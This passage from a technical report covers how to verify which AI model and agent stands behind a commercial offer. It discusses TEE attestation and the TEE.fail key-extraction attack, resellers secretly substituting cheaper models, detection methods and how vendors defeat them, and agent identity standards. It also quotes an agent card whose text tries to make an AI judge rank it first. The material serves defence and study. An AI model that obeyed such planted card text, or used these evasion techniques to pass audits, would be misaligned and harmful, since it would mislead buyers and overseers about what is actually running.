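| H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% less throughput | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 | Mistral 7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time | 74% longer between units of text | Schambach and colleagues |
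| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 64 | 35% longer between units of text | Schambach and colleagues |
| B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, four or eight GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% or 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified server software | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, limited request rate | 1.1% less throughput | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Four other models, generating at full load | 13–28% less throughput | Yin and Wang |

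Wang and colleagues report higher figures in their paper, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divided by the protected throughput instead of the normal one.

Much of the variation comes from software. Server programs normally send one result to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. Protected mode prevents this overlap, so the GPU waits. Asad and Grunseid installed patches that restore the overlap and tested another model on a single B200. It lost less than 1% as they varied the number of simultaneous requests, but the loss reached 6.5% with one combination of long inputs and outputs. On a B300, Yin and Wang raised one model's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 units of text per second by switching off one scheduling option. Without protection, the throughput was 4,522.

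Both Blackwell studies come from companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's main numbers come from single runs. The large slowdowns they report are still informative, since a seller has little reason to exaggerate them. Yin and Wang also found that faster GPUs lose a larger share of their speed. The same server software lost about 10% on a cheaper Blackwell card and 26% on a B300, because a faster GPU speeds up everything except the encrypted transfers.

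Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15–25% more capacity. At a 15% loss, the vendor needs about 18% more GPUs to serve the same customers (1/0.85 ≈ 1.18). This is affordable for an agent that handles deposits of several thousand dollars, but the vendor would have to include it in the price.

### TEE.fail

Attestation fails if somebody copies the attestation key. In October 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server can do this. The Hacker News (2025) reports that their attack, TEE.fail, uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to inspect the traffic between the processor and its memory. Two other attacks on TEEs had appeared weeks earlier.

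In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted a key from an Intel server whose attestation status was fully up to date. They used it to sign attestation reports for software running outside any TEE, and the reports passed as fully trusted. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's recent server processors. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such physical attacks at about $170,000, and some companies had dismissed the attacks as too expensive for anyone outside a laboratory.

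A vendor that wanted to cheat this way would need to steal the key from only one machine. It could then use that key to sign forged reports about any other server, including all its cheap ones. Revoking the key's certificate would stop this, but Intel would first have to learn of the theft.

Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own, as the vendor in the earlier example did with the honest server's report, so they didn't need to extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU. Normally, honest software in the CPU's TEE ensures that the GPU evidence belongs to the same machine, but a forged CPU report removes that assurance. The researchers ran unprotected GPU workloads while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

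According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations. Their position makes sense for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the hospital mainly fears hackers and careless administrators, and the cloud company guards its buildings. It is less reassuring for trust between agents, because the party with a reason to cheat may own the server. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain projects, which let strangers join with their own machines if the attestation looks valid.

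One remedy is better memory encryption. Intel and AMD encrypt memory in a way that can turn identical data into identical encrypted data, which an observer can compare. Chuang and colleagues call for research into alternatives that work for large memories. Intel has told the researchers that an update can't change the encryption, so existing chips will stay vulnerable.

The other remedies limit who can touch the hardware. A verifier can require proof that a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only a list of individual processors in known locations. The vendor could rent such a server but would have no physical access to it. Several blockchain projects are introducing both methods, according to the researchers' 2026 account.

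Later designs treat the problem inconsistently. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the memory connection. Schambach and colleagues list memory probing among the attacks that EnclaveX should withstand, but their system relies on Intel TDX, from which TEE.fail extracted keys by probing memory.

### Whom the manufacturer has to trust

The manufacturer must trust the chip makers, usually Intel or AMD for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU. Chip makers certify the attestation keys, so one that certified a key held outside a genuine chip could make any software look protected. They may also supply reference values and run verification services. PAL\*M's prototype, for example, uses an NVIDIA service to check the GPU's evidence.

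An agent checking the attestation must also trust whoever has physical access to the server. If the vendor keeps the server in its own office, the TEE.fail attack removes most of the attestation's value. If an independent cloud company runs the server and vouches for its location, the vendor would need that company's staff to help it cheat.

Who publishes the reference values matters just as much. If the vendor supplies the expected hash for its own agent program, it could write a program that hashes the promised model and then answers with a smaller one, and every measurement would match. The manufacturer needs access to the program's source code, or an auditor who has examined that code and publishes the program's hash. The hash of the weights should come from the model's developer.

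Evidence about one server also doesn't cover everything an agent depends on. Forough and colleagues note that an agent's databases, tools and partner agents may lie outside the protected part. In the chain of reading, summarising and ordering agents, each agent needs its own evidence, and the ordering agent has to verify the summarising agent's evidence before using the assessment. Forough and colleagues list attestation across such chains as an open problem and find no established framework for a whole system of agents.

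Finally, attestation works only if whoever runs the model cooperates. The vendor may have no model of its own and instead send each prompt to another company's service. If that company provides no attestation reports, the manufacturer has to look for signs of substitution in the answers.

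## Checking which model answered without trusted hardware

If the purchasing agent's vendor buys its answers from another company, that company may itself be a reseller, and any company in the chain can serve a different model from the one it sells. If none of them offers an attestation report, the manufacturer can still ask for a mathematical proof of the computation, recompute some of the answers, ask for a notarised record of what a model service returned, or test the answers statistically. The guarantees get weaker in that order, and the demands on the vendor get roughly lighter.

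### Why companies swap models

A company can save money by running a smaller model than the one the customer ordered, because it needs less GPU memory and computation. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a company can also run a quantised version of the right model, which changes the answers much less. Some companies switch models for other reasons, for example because the first one is overloaded.

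*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is among "shadow APIs". These unofficial services resell access to closed models such as GPT-5 through their own accounts and don't disclose where they send the requests. Customers use them because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the study appeared.

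Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three services. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of prompts and finds the known model with the most similar responses. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the best match was not the advertised model. In another three, the best match was the advertised model, but the responses were unusually far from the official ones. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

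Some mismatches pointed to a more expensive model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution but not proof. In a controlled trial with three substitutions they set up, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so errors of this kind can't account for 11 mismatches.

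A service can also run the right model but give worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, yet it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning time to save money. A wrong model can score close to the right one on an easy test. Qwen2.5-7B came within two percentage points of GPT-4o-mini on a set of science questions, but scored 3% against 14% on competition mathematics. A service's price did not predict how much accuracy its customers lost.

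### Proving the computation

With a zero-knowledge proof, the vendor could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. This takes three steps:

1. The model's developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash does.
2. The vendor runs the model on the prompt and generates a proof that the answer follows from the prompt and the committed weights.
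3. The manufacturer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

The manufacturer needs neither the weights nor a powerful computer. It may seem impossible to check a computation without repeating it, but a simple case shows how this can work. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the vendor claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Working out *C* from scratch takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The manufacturer can instead choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

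*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*.

This takes only about 50 million multiplications, because each step multiplies a table by a single column. If any entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides almost always differ. The vendor can't tailor *C* to the test, because it has to send *C* before it learns *r*.

Proof systems combine similar random checks with cryptography that hides the tables. The resulting proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that proving is typically at least 1,000 times slower than the computation itself, because the prover has to perform computationally intensive cryptographic operations for every elementary step.

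Published times for generating proofs are far too long for a negotiation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, per token (a word or part of a word) for zkTorch with the model Llama 2 7B. For zkLLM, it cites 803 seconds per pass through the larger Llama 2 13B, plus 986 seconds to generate commitments. In a 2026 comparison, Anchuri and colleagues measured 388 seconds for zkLLM with Llama 2 7B on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

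A model normally makes one pass for each token it writes, so if each pass takes 803 seconds to prove, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. The vendor may not need that long, because a single pass over the finished answer computes the model's predictions at every position, and in principle the vendor could prove only that pass. But if proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, proving even one pass through the promised 70-billion-parameter model would take over an hour on comparable hardware. A manufacturer might wait that long before a very large payment, but not for each message about sensor prices.

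### Why a rerun gives a different answer

If the weights are public, the manufacturer or an auditor can load the model and rerun some of the prompts the vendor answered. They can't require identical text, because honest vendors fail that test. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copy of the same model, with each set to always choose the most likely token. No service's answers exactly matched those from their copy.

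Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again gives 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

GPUs use whichever order is fastest at that moment, which can depend on the type of chip and on how many other customers' requests they are handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks. Everything after that token may be different. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, again with no randomness in its choice of tokens.

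### How DiFR allows for rounding

In DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", the verifier feeds the vendor's finished answer through the model and checks which token the model would have chosen at each position, instead of generating a new answer. One early difference therefore can't throw off the rest of the comparison. This is also faster, because the model can process all the positions at once.

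The verifier also has to reproduce the randomness. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, and many server programs do this by adding a random number to the model's score for each token and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If the vendor discloses the seed, the verifier can add exactly the same numbers. For one position in an answer, the totals might look like this:

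| Next word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| agree | 1.50 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| refuse | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.60 |

The verifier would have chosen "accept". If the vendor's answer has "agree", the gap is only 0.01, which rounding can explain. If it has "refuse", the gap is 1.70, which rounding can hardly explain. DiFR caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from machines known to be honest.

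In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the vendor was honest. DiFR could distinguish a model quantised to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one of the three models, the smallest changes were hard to detect when the honest machines used different kinds of GPU, because the differences between those machines' outputs were already larger.

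The seed also makes DiFR harder to cheat. A simpler test measures how unlikely the vendor's tokens are, on average, under the promised model. The researchers defeated it by adjusting how much randomness a quantised model used until the average matched the expected value. This method did not work against DiFR, which checks each token against the one the seed should have produced.

If the vendor won't disclose seeds, the manufacturer can ask for answers generated without randomness and check those. But a dishonest vendor could then use the promised model only for such requests. Customers of a closed model can't use DiFR, because only the developer and its partners have the weights.

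### How many answers to rerun

The manufacturer can rerun a random sample of the vendor's answers instead of all of them. If a share ε of the answers comes from the wrong model, a randomly chosen answer comes from the right one with probability 1 − ε, and the chance that *n* independent random checks all find the right model is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The manufacturer can rule out any value of ε that would make a clean result very unlikely, say less likely than α. The largest value it can't rule out satisfies (1 − ε)ⁿ = α. Solving for ε gives the bound

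ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*),

which holds with confidence 1 − α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. With 59 clean checks, 0.05^(1/59) is about 0.9505, so at most 4.95% of the answers are wrong. With 58 checks, the limit would be 5.03%, so 59 is the smallest number that brings it below 5%. Getting it below 1% takes 299.

The vendor must not know in advance which answers the manufacturer will check, or be able to replace them afterwards. Signed messages prevent replacement. The bound also assumes that a rerun always exposes a wrong answer, but a short reply from a slightly quantised model may not contain enough tokens for DiFR to detect the difference. If each rerun catches only 80% of wrong answers, the bound after 59 clean checks rises from 4.95% to 6.2%.

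A vendor that rarely substitutes a cheap model can still do so for the answer that matters most. If it substitutes the model for just one of 1,000 messages, the one that sets the final price, 59 random checks have a 5.9% chance of including that message. The manufacturer should therefore always rerun the messages that commit it to spending money, and check the others at random.

### Checking one path through the model

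Anchuri and colleagues propose a check for a manufacturer that can't run the model itself. A language model consists of layers of simple units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome, its activation, to the next layer. The protocol tests a few neurons instead of all of them:

1. After training, the developer publishes the root of a hash tree over the weights.
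2. The vendor runs the model and sends its answer, along with the root of a second hash tree over all the activations.
3. The manufacturer replies with a random number. It selects a neuron in the last layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the prompt.
4. For each neuron on this path, the vendor reveals the weights, the incoming activations and the result, and proves that they belong to the two hash trees.
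5. The manufacturer recomputes each of these neurons and rejects the answer if any result is wrong.

The vendor has to commit to the activations before it learns the path, so it can't make only the part that the manufacturer will check look right. With Llama 2 7B on an RTX 3090, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.4 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 MB, nearly 20 times the size of a zkLLM proof, but the vendor can produce it tens of thousands of times faster.

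This speed depends on trace separation, the assumption that if two models give clearly different outputs, their activations also differ in so many places that a random path will run into a mismatch. The researchers compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which has very similar weights, and found differences in every part of the network, about 20 times larger at the end than at the beginning. They also tried to forge activations that would fit the promised model's weights, and none of about 3.5 million simulated checks came close to accepting a forgery.

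Their formal guarantee covers only a vendor that runs another model and submits that model's activations unchanged. A vendor could instead alter a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, one random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it, and the manufacturer would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance. The researchers leave protection against such attacks on language models as an open problem. They also want to study quantised models further, since rounding errors could mask cheating. Every proof also reveals some of the model's weights, which few developers of closed models would accept.

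If the manufacturer can hire two vendors and trusts that at least one is honest, it can use another method from the same paper. When the vendors disagree about an answer, they compare their calculations at the halfway point. If they agree there, the first difference lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They keep halving the interval until a single step remains, which the manufacturer computes itself to see which vendor is right. For a calculation of a million steps, this takes 20 rounds. Both vendors must do their arithmetic in exactly the same way, or rounding differences will make them disagree even when both are honest.

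### Notarised records from a closed service

If the purchasing agent uses a closed model, such as one of OpenAI's, the vendor sends each prompt to the developer's service and passes on the reply. The manufacturer might settle for evidence that the reply came from that service. A saved copy of the exchange isn't enough, because the connection is encrypted with TLS, the standard for secure websites. Both sides of a TLS session share the same secret keys, so the vendor could write a reply itself and protect it with those keys, and no outsider could tell the difference.

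A notary solves this by taking part in the vendor's connection to the model company. In a common design, the vendor and the notary each hold only a share of the keys until the reply has arrived, so the vendor can't forge one alone. The notary then signs a record of the encrypted exchange. Later, the vendor can reveal the prompt and the reply from this record while hiding its account password. The model company doesn't have to change anything.

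*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) builds such records into a wider system for agents called VET, for "verifiable execution traces". Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the kind of proof required for each. An agent might use notarised records for its language model and a TEE for public data such as market prices. The researchers built a trading agent that proves each of its decisions in this way. Notarised requests typically took less than three times as long as direct ones.

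VET protects against whoever hosts the agent, here the vendor, but assumes that the model company is honest. If OpenAI's server reports that a certain model wrote the reply, the notary confirms only that the server reported this. A notarised record from a reseller is much weaker evidence because it traces the reply to the reseller, not to the developer. The vendor can also request ten replies and show the manufacturer only the one it likes, since a proof of one exchange doesn't reveal the others.

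### Testing the answers alone

When nobody cooperates, the manufacturer can still send prompts and study the responses. Asking the model for its name is a poor test. When Cai and colleagues used a hidden instruction to tell three models that they were Llama, made by Meta, the models usually said they were. Text classifiers can tell very different models apart, with about 98% accuracy in an earlier study. But the classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to distinguish the outputs of original and quantised models were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

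Other tests compare whole collections of answers. Model equality testing, for example, takes one set from the suspect service and one from a trusted copy, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then calculates

difference = (average matches within set 1) + (average matches within set 2) − 2 × (average matches between the sets).

If both sets come from the same model, answers should match as often between the sets as within them, so the result is close to zero. If answers match at 10 positions on average within each set but at only 8 between them, the result is 10 + 10 − (2 × 8) = 4. To find out whether 4 is unusual, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two sets 1,000 times, and counts how often the result is at least 4.

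A vendor can defeat this test by using a substitute model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large model with answers from its 8-bit version. When 20% came from the 8-bit version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest vendor. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the quantised version.

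As with machine-written text, the number of answers a tester needs grows with the inverse square of the total variation distance. If a fifth of the answers come from another model, that distance is a fifth as large as under full substitution, so the tester needs about 25 times as many answers.

### The tests of October 2026

A test can collect more answers if each one is short. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service to pick at random from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and the options they pick too often differ from model to model. The test asks five such questions 50 times each.

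Suppose a trusted copy of the promised model, asked 1,000 times, chose red 600 times, blue 300 times and green 100 times. If the vendor's service runs the same model, it should choose red about 30 times, blue 15 times and green 5 times in 50 answers. If it instead chooses them 20, 20 and 10 times, a standard chi-squared test puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at just under 1%. The test combines the results of the five questions so that one very clear difference can outweigh four unclear ones.

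The researchers tried this on every possible substitution among 16 models, including several released in 2026. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit took 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 for a set of trusted answers that the tester can reuse. In simulations where half of the requests went to a substitute, the researchers could estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points from 250 requests, and within 2 points from 2,500.

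At these prices, 25 times as many requests would still cost little more than a dollar, so mixing in a few substituted answers is no longer a strong defence against a patient tester. A bigger problem is that a vendor can recognise the test. Few real customers ask for a random colour 50 times in a row, and a vendor could send only those requests to the promised model. Miao and colleagues do not solve this problem.

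Honest services can also fail the audits. When the researchers kept the right model but added an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the audits. This matters especially for agents, because the vendor of a purchasing agent always gives the model its own instructions. The manufacturer would have to test the promised model with the same instructions, which the vendor may want to keep secret.

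Another October system, SUMMARK, avoids some of these difficulties with the provider's help. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses the short reasoning summaries that many models now show next to their answers. An auditor gives each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor can then count the listed words in any summary to check whether they fit the claimed model. This requires no special prompt that a dishonest provider could recognise. But the provider has to take part from the start, and it could still have the promised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

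Except for SUMMARK, which plants a signal in advance, these tests work like detectors for fake photos or texts and have the same weaknesses. A vendor can adjust its service until it passes a published test, and most alarms are false where cheating is rare. With LLMmap's error rates, only about 24% of alarms would be correct if 1% of services cheated. A failed test is therefore strong evidence against an anonymous reseller but much weaker evidence against a large cloud company with a reputation to lose.

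The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | What the verifier must have | Cost | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer's commitment to the weights | Minutes of proving per pass, even for a model with 7 billion parameters | The cryptography is secure |
| Rerun with DiFR | The weights, the seeds and a GPU | One pass for each sampled answer | The vendor can't predict which answers the verifier will check |
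| Random path | The developer's commitment to the weights | About 20 milliseconds and 3.4 MB per path | The vendor runs another model but doesn't forge activations |
| Notarised record | The notary's public key | Usually less than three times the duration of a direct request | The notary doesn't help the vendor cheat, and the model company serves the model it names |
| Statistical test | Access to a trusted copy of the model with the same settings | From $0.003 to $0.048 for 250 requests | The vendor doesn't recognise the test |

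## Names, certificates and registries for agents

Knowing which model wrote an offer doesn't tell the buyer who sent it. The buyer needs a name for the sender so that it can hold somebody to the offer or avoid an agent that has cheated before. It also needs a way to check that the agent using the name has a right to it.

### What a name can refer to

A name can refer to a model, a configured agent, one running instance of that agent, or the operator. Suppose the supplier's agent quotes 500 sensors for $481.93 by mistake. The supplier's engineers need the instance's name to find the process that made the error and read its logs. They can use the configuration's name, such as version 3.2 of the quoting agent, to find other instances that may have the same fault. The buyer mainly needs the operator's name. An agent has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so the buyer can enforce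 a contract only against a person or a company.

### Why agents break rules made for people

A passport works partly because its holder can't be in two places at once, but an operator can copy an agent, key included, to a thousand machines within minutes. A valid signature then shows that one of the thousand copies signed, but not which one. If the operator revokes the key because one copy misbehaved, all the others stop working too. Each copy also gives a thief another place to steal the key from. If every copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

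Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with every request, so anyone who intercepts it can use it. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that such keys don't prove identity. A private key is safer because the agent signs with it and never sends it.

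Agents also change more easily than people. An operator can replace an agent's instructions, tools or model overnight and keep its name, so a good record may be a poor guide to the agent's later behavior. After a restart, an agent may remember nothing of the deal it was negotiating, even though its key still works.

### An early proposal

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed naming each instance, which they define as roughly one chat session with one user. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the history of that aircraft as well as to facts about its type. Besides a unique identifier, an ID could carry or link to information about:

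- behaviour, such as earlier incidents
- properties, such as test results
- context, such as the agent's instructions and memory
- relationships, such as which agent started this one and which agents it has started itself

If a fraudster's agent starts 200 others to send out offers, the relationship entries would let an investigator trace all of them to the original.

An encrypted connection stops an attacker from altering a genuine ID on its way to the buyer. By checking the issuer's signature, the buyer can detect an ID that an attacker made up and attributed to a trusted issuer. It is harder to stop an attacker from attaching somebody else's genuine ID to its own agent, because the buyer needs proof that the ID belongs to the agent presenting it. The buyer must also trust whoever wrote the ID.

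Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. They thought a payment service might slow down agents without IDs but should still admit them. They also worried that an ID could expose the agent's user or its private instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents, although IDs also let a service restrict one harmful agent without blocking the rest.

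Companies now build narrower designs that identify a program, a domain or a key, and mostly leave out the history of incidents.

| Design | Who issues the identity | What the issuer checks | What the other agent checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificate (SPIFFE) | A server of the company that runs the agent | Which program is running, and where | The certificate chain and possession of the key | It expires, often within hours |
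| Signed agent card (A2A) | The operator itself | Nothing | The signature, and whose key made it | The operator withdraws the key |
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority | The link to a domain name | The domain, the key and the log record | The registration is no longer current |
| Signed web request (Web Bot Auth) | The operator, through its own domain | Nothing | The signature on each request | The operator removes the key from its published list |
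| Decentralised identifier (AgentDID) | Whoever sets up the agent; outside issuers add credentials | Nothing for the identifier; the model, tools and origin for credentials | A signed answer to a nonce, and credentials from issuers it trusts | The owner replaces the key; credentials expire |

### Short-lived certificates for running programs

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives certificates to running programs, which cloud engineers call workloads. When the supplier's quoting agent starts, it asks a local service for a certificate. The service identifies the program through the operating system and the cluster software, then looks up its name. In the convention Red Hat uses, the name combines the company's trust domain with the program's namespace and account, for example supplier.example/ns/sales/sa/quotes.

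Engineers don't have to put a secret in the agent's files beforehand, so copying the files doesn't give anyone a key. Copies of the agent on different machines receive different keys, but share a name if they run under the same account.

SPIFFE is the most established of the five designs. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, list it as a "graduated" standard of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, its status for mature projects. Otsuka and colleagues report that Vault, a widely used program for managing secrets, has supported SPIFFE directly since version 1.21. They rate SPIFFE as ready for production, but warn that it authenticates the container and not the content. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE covers the machine and the program but not the weights, so a certified quoting agent can still run a different model.

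These certificates work best inside one company. The buyer's software doesn't contain the supplier's root key, so the two companies have to exchange root keys before their agents can check each other. The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is working on common rules for programs that deal with each other across such boundaries. NIST describes WIMSE as an emerging standard that builds on SPIFFE and on OAuth, a system for granting limited access. AIMS, a broader draft submitted to the group, covers an agent's whole lifecycle, but its security sections were unfinished when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026.

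*A2A Trust* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, argues that no current standard lets a service verify that the agent calling it was legitimately started by another agent. The proposal would record that origin in certificates.

### Agent cards and how many there are

In the A2A protocol, an agent introduces itself with a card, a file that the operator publishes at a fixed place on its domain. Eight of the card's 14 possible fields are required, including the agent's name, a description, its skills and the address for requests. The signature is optional. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the specification only recommends that clients verify signatures when a card has them. Someone who alters a signed card could therefore delete the signature to avoid detection, unless the client refuses unsigned cards.

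Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol, released in March 2026, includes exact rules for signing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol. Huawei, for example, uses it to connect its phone assistant with other companies' apps.

Public cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, or one for every 116,000 domains. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports cards from 65 of 22,341 organisations in a catalogue of API providers, but a program that follows the standard could read only ten of these. One reason is that publishers aren't told when they make a mistake. Neither search could reach cards inside private networks, where much of the production use may be.

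A card with a valid signature can still contain misleading text. An AI model reads the description when it chooses between suppliers, so an operator can write the description to influence that choice. Two reviewers of the 310 cards judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. According to the malicious one, its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. GPT-5.5, the best-performing AI judge in Guirao Aguilera and colleagues' test, flagged 25 of the 28 problem cards, but also 14 of the 282 harmless ones.

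### Looking up the supplier's agent

Suppose the purchasing agent wants an offer from a supplier that publishes a signed card. It could proceed like this:

1. It takes the supplier's domain name from a source that it already trusts, such as an earlier contract or a trade directory. If it took the domain from an incoming message, a fraudster could supply a look-alike domain and pass every later check.
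2. It fetches the card from the fixed place on that domain over an encrypted connection. The website's certificate shows that the server answers for the domain.
3. It tests the signature on the card. According to Ghumare, the signature block can give a web address where the verifier finds the public key. The agent should accept only an address on the supplier's domain, because a forger would list one of its own.
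4. It checks that the address for requests also belongs to the supplier. In an attack called shadowing, a forger copies a trusted card and changes only this address.
5. It sends that address a nonce and its own name, and the supplier's agent signs both. The buyer's agent checks the answer against a certificate for the supplier's agent, or against a key that the supplier publishes on its domain.
6. It checks that nobody has revoked the key, and then asks for a price.

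A fraudster can copy the card because it is public, but can't answer in the fifth step without the private key. The answer includes the buyer's name for the same reason that a signed offer names its recipient. A2A leaves this step to other standards, so the two companies have to choose a method.

The signature on the card is useful even when the connection already authenticates the server, because the connection protects the card only in transit. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for a toolkit that developers use to build agents, notes that the signature remains valid after somebody has stored the card or passed it through a registry.

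According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a company must also decide for itself which signers it accepts, where it gets their keys, and what happens when a signer revokes a key. If all six steps succeed, the buyer knows that whoever controls the supplier's domain vouches for this agent. The buyer still needs proof of authority to know whether the agent may grant a discount.

### A genuine server with a false card

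Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares an agent card to a business card, because anyone can print one that claims a medical degree. The company's prototype, described in May, ties each card to the program that serves it. When an agent starts, a helper program fetches a SPIFFE certificate and signs the card with the matching key. Controlling software then checks the certificate chain and confirms that the program is allowed to serve that card. A look-alike agent running under another account fails the check.

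In August, Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) described how an attacker can change a card before it is signed, which the check misses. A card passes through a build system and one or more storage places before the agent starts. If an attacker gets into the storage and changes the card's address for orders, the supplier's genuine agent starts with the false card, and the helper signs it. The program, key and certificate are all real, so the buyer sends its order to the attacker.

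Red Hat's solution is to sign the card when the company builds it, before it goes into storage. It uses Sigstore, an open-source signing system:

1. The build system proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes.
2. The build system signs the card together with a record of the source code it came from.
3. It enters the signature in a public log and throws the private key away.

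Before the agent goes into use, the controlling software checks that the signature matches the card, came from the expected source code and build process, and is in the log. The altered card fails because the attacker can't get a certificate in the build system's name and has no long-lived signing key to steal.

The card needs both signatures. The build system's signature shows where the card came from, and the running program's signature shows that the right agent is serving it. An attacker who controls the approved build process can still get a false card signed. Red Hat also notes that neither signature proves that the agent has the skills it advertises.

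The prototype accepts cards without a build signature so that older agents keep working, even when it blocks cards whose build signature is wrong. An easier attack is therefore to replace a stored card with one that has no build signature. The supplier could prevent this by keeping a list of agents that have switched to signed cards and refusing unsigned cards from those agents.

### Names that depend on a domain

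The Agent Name Service (ANS) builds on companies' existing domain names. The project's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, gives the example v1.0.0.payments.example.com, which consists of a version number and a domain. A registration authority records the name, and a public log keeps evidence of the registration. Another agent can then check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that the agent it is talking to holds the key.

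If the operator registers a new version whenever it changes the agent's tools or instructions, a buyer can tell from the version number that the agent has changed since the buyer tested it. The domain's owner can search the log for registrations that nobody in the company ordered.

The published specifications are still drafts. The Linux Foundation hosts the project, which offers a working reference implementation and libraries in Go, Rust and Java. Each application sets its own rules for what a verified agent may do.

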